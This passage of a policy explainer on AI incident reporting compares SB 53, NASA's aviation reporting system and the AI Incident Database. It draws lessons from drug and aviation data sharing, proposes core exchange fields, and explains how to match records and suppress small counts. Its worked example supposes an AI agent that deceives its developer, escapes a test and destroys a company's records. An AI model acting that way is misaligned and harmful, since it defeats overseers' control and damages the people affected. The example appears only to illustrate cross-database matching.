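| Dimension | California SB 53 | US Aviation Safety Reporting System | AIID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mainly accountability | Learning | Learning |
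| Who reports, and to whom | Developers and the public, to a state office | Aviation staff, to NASA | Anyone, to a non-profit's editors |
| Type of incident | Safety, and theft of model weights | Safety | Safety, rights and some security |
| How far the risk went | Mostly actual harm | Hazards and near misses | Harm and near misses |
| Enforcement | Mandatory for developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
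| Reporter's identity | Confidential | Confidential; NASA removes names | Public if the contributor wishes |
| What follows | Review, possible transfer, yearly summary | Safety warnings and an anonymised database | A public entry |

Wei and Heim find that few reporting systems achieve both learning and accountability, because people report less freely to an agency that can fine them. The US aviation regulator therefore handed its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

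NASA runs an incident reporting system for aviation and a copy of it for railways, which attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers compete fiercely and, unlike airlines, have almost no unions to help run such a scheme, so the railway system may be a better guide than the aviation one to how many of them would take part.

### Three ways to combine the records

**One central database** would hold every full report, and its staff could merge duplicates and apply one coding scheme. A single contact point can also simplify reporting. For example, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of spills, rail accidents and suspicious activity at sea and sends each to the right agency. Without such a centre, companies can face many overlapping requirements. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. But a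 central AI database would need many governments to share confidential reports with one operator, and a single leak could expose all of them.

With **linked databases**, each authority keeps the full reports it receives and shares only a short set of core fields, which all the authorities define in the same way. Wei and Heim describe CSET's proposal as a version of this, with one reporting standard across government, industry and non-profits. The design depends on everyone coding the core fields well and on somebody maintaining the links.

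**Publishing only totals** requires the least trust. If California reports 12 incidents, the EU nine and New York seven, the number of separate incidents could be anywhere from 12 (if California's include all the others) to 28 (if none overlap). The totals alone can't narrow that range, and the overlap may be different next year.

Linked databases are the best of these options for measuring trends across countries, and the public would see only the totals. Drug regulators and aviation authorities already work roughly like this.

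### How drug regulators share side-effect reports

Thalidomide, a sedative that many doctors gave for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children before companies withdrew it in the early 1960s. Each country had seen only some of the cases. In 1968 ten countries began pooling their reports of suspected side effects through the World Health Organization. A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, now runs the resulting database, VigiBase, which holds tens of millions of reports from more than 150 countries.

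A report starts with a doctor, patient or drug company. To be valid it needs an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. The national authority or company enters it in an electronic format called E2B, which regulators and drug makers from Europe, Japan and the United States first agreed in the 1990s. Several of its features would suit AI incidents:

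- Each case has a worldwide number, made up of a country code, the sender's name and the sender's own number. Everyone who forwards the report keeps that number.
- The sender gives separate dates for when it first received the report and when it last learned something new.
- Reactions carry a code from a shared medical dictionary, along with the dictionary's version.
- An empty field can carry a reason, such as "unknown", "not asked" or "masked" for privacy.

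Countries joined to get access to pooled data, because a rare side effect may produce only one or two cases in each country. To become a full member, a country needs a national centre that can send reports in a compatible form. Companies wanted a single format because they have to report the same case to many regulators. Several regulators later made that format compulsory.

The common format has not made national figures comparable, because countries differ in who reports, how often, and whether they collect mild reactions. Some also withhold the written description of the case. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that device manufacturers legally required to report submit 90% of the reports in one US database, so a country without that requirement would have a very different mix of reports. VigiBase is useful for finding unexpected links between drugs and reactions, but it is a poor guide to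 which country has more side effects.

### How aviation authorities code the same occurrence

Aviation has a stronger legal basis for sharing records. Under an annex to the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries investigate accidents and send data on those involving larger aircraft to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency. The agency's coding scheme, ADREP, has fixed categories such as "runway excursion" for an aircraft that leaves the runway.

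The EU built on this scheme. A regulation in force since 2015 requires pilots, engineers and other staff to report certain occurrences within 72 hours. National authorities code the reports and send them to a central EU database. Each record must have a headline, the responsible authority's file number, the date in universal time, the place, the class and category of occurrence, the type of event, a risk rating and a narrative. Authorities leave names and addresses out of the database. The European Commission gave them free software that already contained the codes, which removed much of the cost of joining.

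A country may have more reports simply because its staff are more willing to report. Narratives come in many languages, and some coders choose a broad category where others choose a precise one. Many accidents lack a published final report.

Aviation also shows how a database can benefit from several sources. A study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reached the US regulator's database. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that other sources had also submitted.

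AI has no equivalent of the Chicago Convention, and software agents don't carry registration numbers as aircraft do. As with drugs, though, a few large companies will have to report the same event to several authorities, which gives them a reason to support a common format.

### The minimum for an exchange

Authorities could start with a record much shorter than the OECD's 29 criteria:

| Field | Rule |
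|---|---|
| Shared incident identifier | The first authority to record the event assigns it; later ones store it beside their own number |
| Event date | Local date where the harm occurred, marked exact, estimated or unknown |
| Report dates | When the authority received the first report, and when it last received new facts |
| Jurisdiction | Where the harm occurred and where the report was filed, in separate fields |
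| Legal basis | The law, article and version, or "none" for a voluntary or news report |
| Coding version | The taxonomy and its version |
| Status | New, amended, merged or withdrawn |

Analysts can use the two report dates to build a reporting triangle for each authority, and the legal basis to tell whether a jump in reports came from a new law. Type of harm, severity and the developer's name are also useful, but authorities may have to limit who sees the name.

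Formal standards may eventually replace such a list. McGregor wrote in June 2026 that the OECD's framework had led to work on incident standards at ETSI, a European standards body, and at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). He describes both efforts as processes and gives no date for a finished standard. A database can adopt the fields above now and translate them to a formal standard later if it stores the coding version.

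### Matching one event in three places

Suppose an AI agent deceives its Californian developer, escapes from a test and destroys records at a company in Dublin. The event is serious enough that both California's law and the EU's require a report, so the developer reports it to both authorities. AIID's editors also add it to their database from news reports.

| | California | EU AI Office | AIID |
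|---|---|---|---|
| Own number | CA-2027-014 | EU-2027-031 | 2140 |
| Developer's reference | X-77 | X-77 | None |
| Event date | 3 March 2027 | 4 March 2027 | 4 March 2027 |
| First report | 16 March | 12 March | 20 March |
| Place of harm | Ireland | Ireland | Ireland |
| Legal basis | SB 53 | Article 55 | None |
| Description | Confidential | Confidential | Public |

The two authorities exchange only the core fields and the developer's reference, X-77. Because both records include this reference, the authorities can link them without reading each other's descriptions. The AI Office received its report first, so its number becomes the shared identifier. The Californian record is dated a day earlier because the developer used Pacific time.

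AIID's entry has no reference, but it is public. Staff at the AI Office can download AIID's data and compare it with their own files, so nothing confidential leaves the building. They need a way to score possible matches. The usual method asks how much more often a field agrees for two records of the same event than for records of different events. With invented percentages:

| Field | Agrees if same event | Agrees if different events | Ratio |
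|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 99% | 20% | 4.95 |
| Date, within two days | 90% | 2% | 45 |
| Country of harm | 95% | 25% | 3.8 |
| Type of harm | 80% | 30% | 2.7 |

If all four agree, the ratios multiply to about 2,260. Suppose the office has 40 reports, AIID has 50 possible counterparts, and about 20 of the 2,000 possible pairs are real matches. The odds that a random pair matches are 20 to 1,980, or 1 to 99. Multiplying by 2,260 gives odds of about 23 to 1, a 96% chance that the records describe the same event. If the type of harm disagreed, its ratio would be 20% / 70% = 0.29 and the chance would drop to 71%, so a person should check. VigiBase's operators use a similar score to find duplicate drug reports.

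The calculation treats the fields as independent, so it overstates the certainty of a match when one developer has several incidents in the same week. An official should confirm every match that affects a published count.

Two authorities that are not allowed to share developers' names can compare coded versions instead. An ordinary hash, which turns a name into a fixed string of characters, offers little protection because anyone could hash the names of the few dozen likely developers and look for a match. A hash that also requires a secret key, held only by the authorities, prevents this. Both authorities must spell each name identically before hashing it, or the coded versions won't match.

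The three records describe one incident, which counts once in the worldwide total and once in each authority's total. The AI Office should publish its link to AIID only if the developer has already acknowledged filing a report, since the link alone would reveal that the company had filed one.

### Publishing small counts

There are so few frontier developers that a total can identify one of them. Statistical agencies commonly hide counts from one to four. Suppose an authority publishes a total of 21 incidents, with 12 involving property, six involving health and a hidden number involving rights. Anyone can work out by subtraction that the hidden number is three. The authority therefore also has to hide the health count, so that readers know only that health and rights incidents add up to nine.

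Large counts can also reveal how many incidents a company had. If all 12 property incidents came from one developer, the published figure is that developer's own count. If they came from two, each could subtract its own incidents from the total and learn the other's count. The authority should therefore require at least three developers behind any published count, and combine categories or years until it reaches that minimum.

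Incidents that are already public don't need this protection, so the authority can list them separately, as long as readers can't subtract them from the total to work out the hidden figures. The authority should also apply the same rules every year and mark hidden values as hidden instead of leaving them blank.
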